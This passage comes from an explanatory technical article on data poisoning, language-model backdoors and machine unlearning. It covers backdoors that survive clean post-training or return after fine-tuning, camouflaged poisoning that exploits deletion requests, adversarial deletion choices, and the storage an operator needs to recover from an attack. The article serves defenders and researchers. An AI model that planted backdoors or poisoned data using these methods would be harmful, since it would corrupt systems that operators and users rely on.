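Even 10% of the original computing is a lot for a large language model. Sharding is hardly practical either, for the same reason as voting. With 20 shards, each model would have to be about a twentieth of the size.

Developers train language models in several stages, so they might hope that later stages will remove what the attacker put in. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but a backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived several stages of clean post-training. Unidentified poison also remains a problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing unlearning methods as degrading rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

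A behaviour that unlearning has suppressed may also come back. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured their models directly after unlearning, so their results don't show how long an improvement lasts. The most obvious danger is resuming training on data that still contains undiscovered poison, since the model has no evident protection against relearning the backdoor.

If a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can fine-tune it, and a little fine-tuning might restore a backdoor that unlearning has only hidden. *Deep Ignorance* made a similar argument about dangerous knowledge that a model still has. A developer who knows the trigger can test for this by fine-tuning a copy on harmless data and trying the trigger again.

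### Deletion requests that depend on the model

After a deletion, a SISA system should be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch with a new random split of the data. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that this guarantee also requires people to choose what to delete without regard to the models the operator has published. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of what a model has revealed about them.

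They illustrate the problem with a simple system. Suppose the training set has 1,500 messages and an exact copy of each, for a total of 3,000. The operator splits them at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for any message in its shard and "unknown" for any other. The system outputs the majority answer.

In about two thirds of the pairs, the message and its copy are in different shards, so two of the three models have learned the label and the system is right. In the other third, both are in the same shard, so two models answer "unknown" and outvote the one that has learned the label.

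Suppose someone looks at the system's answers and requests the deletion of every message that it labels correctly. About 1,000 messages remain, and the system mislabels all of them. If the operator had retrained from scratch, a new random split would have separated about two thirds of the remaining pairs, and the system would have labelled those correctly. So the system is not in the guaranteed state, even though it has deleted every requested message and retrained every affected model.

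The original split caused this. The deletion requests depended on the split, so the remaining messages reveal something about it, and retraining the affected models doesn't change it. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. They guessed which shard each image was in by finding the model most confident about it, then requested the deletion of images from half of the shards. The models for those shards tended to be less accurate than the others afterward, which a fresh random split would have prevented.

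Adding noise during training defeated this attack, with a modest loss of accuracy. But they used less noise than their proof requires, and they concede that the proof gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. Fully deterministic methods don't have this problem, because retraining from scratch would produce the same split and the same models.

The condition also applies to an operator cleaning up after an attack. If the operator studies the model's mistakes to choose which examples to delete, those choices depend on the model, just as the users' requests did. SISA's guarantee then no longer holds, and it is safer to draw a new split and retrain everything.

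An attacker can exploit deletion more directly through camouflaged poisoning (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), planting two sets of examples that cancel each other out and later requesting the deletion of one. Suppose the SpamBayes filter has learned from equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages. A rival company's name appears in ten of the spam messages and ten of the legitimate ones, all written by the attacker. The name's spam score is 0.5, so the filter ignores it. If the operator deletes the ten legitimate messages, the score rises to 0.95. An operator who finds only half of an attacker's examples can therefore make matters worse by discarding them.

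Deletion requests can also force extra retraining. If an attacker has worked out which records are in which shard, 20 requests, one for each shard, force the operator to retrain all 20 models, whereas 20 random requests would affect about 13.

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, considered people who choose their deletion requests to damage the model as much as possible. They proved that such people can sometimes do more harm if they react to each updated model, or if they know the whole training set rather than only their own data. In experiments on images, they ranked examples by Shapley value, which is how much an example improves the model, on average, when added to different selections of the others. Deleting examples chosen by this ranking damaged the model clearly more than deleting the same number at random. An intruder who wants the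 operator to delete valuable files could use the same ranking to decide which ones to touch.

### What to store before an attack

Whether an operator can retrain with little compute, or at all, depends largely on what they stored before the attack. They need dated copies of the training data, with hashes, to reconstruct what the dataset contained before the intruder arrived. They also need provenance records of which models were trained on each example. With SISA, this means recording each example's shard so that they know which model to retrain.

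Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, are useful only if the operator knows which data the model had trained on when each was saved. Training usually draws small batches from a shuffled dataset. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each batch contains 128 examples, the chance that the model has seen no poison after five batches is less than 0.2%. Nearly every checkpoint from such a run is therefore suspect.

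SISA avoids this by dividing each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each slice is added. To remove an example, the operator returns to the checkpoint saved before its slice was added and retrains from there. For a single randomly placed example, this saves up to a third of the retraining. If nine bad examples are scattered over the shard, the earliest is usually so near the beginning that returning to its checkpoint saves only about 2%.

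Slices would be far more useful after a breach if the operator filled them in order of date. All the data that arrived after the intruder would then be in the last slices. If a share r of the data is older than the intrusion, the cost of retraining from the right checkpoint is about

1 − r²

of the cost of training from scratch. With 50 slices, it is about 4% if only the newest slice is suspect, 19% if the newest tenth of the data is, and 75% if the newest half is. These figures don't depend on how many of the suspect examples are bad, or on whether the operator can tell which ones they are. They also apply to a single model, so the operator doesn't have to accept the loss of accuracy that comes with sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues found that slicing didn't reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same, but they assigned examples to slices at random. Nobody can assume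 the same for slices in order of date, because the model would see the oldest data most often.

Storage costs little by comparison. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, so 50 checkpoints need 1.3 terabytes, or several times that if the operator also saves everything needed to resume training. The operator has to keep the copies somewhere the intruder cannot write to, because an intruder who can alter both the data and the stored hashes can make them match.

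However, keeping old copies conflicts with privacy law. A person entitled to have their records erased may reasonably expect the operator to erase them from the dated copies too. Each checkpoint trained on those records is also a trained model, so the operator has to remove their influence from it as well as from the model in service. The operator can limit the conflict by storing personal data separately and adding it in the last slices, so that earlier checkpoints are never trained on it.
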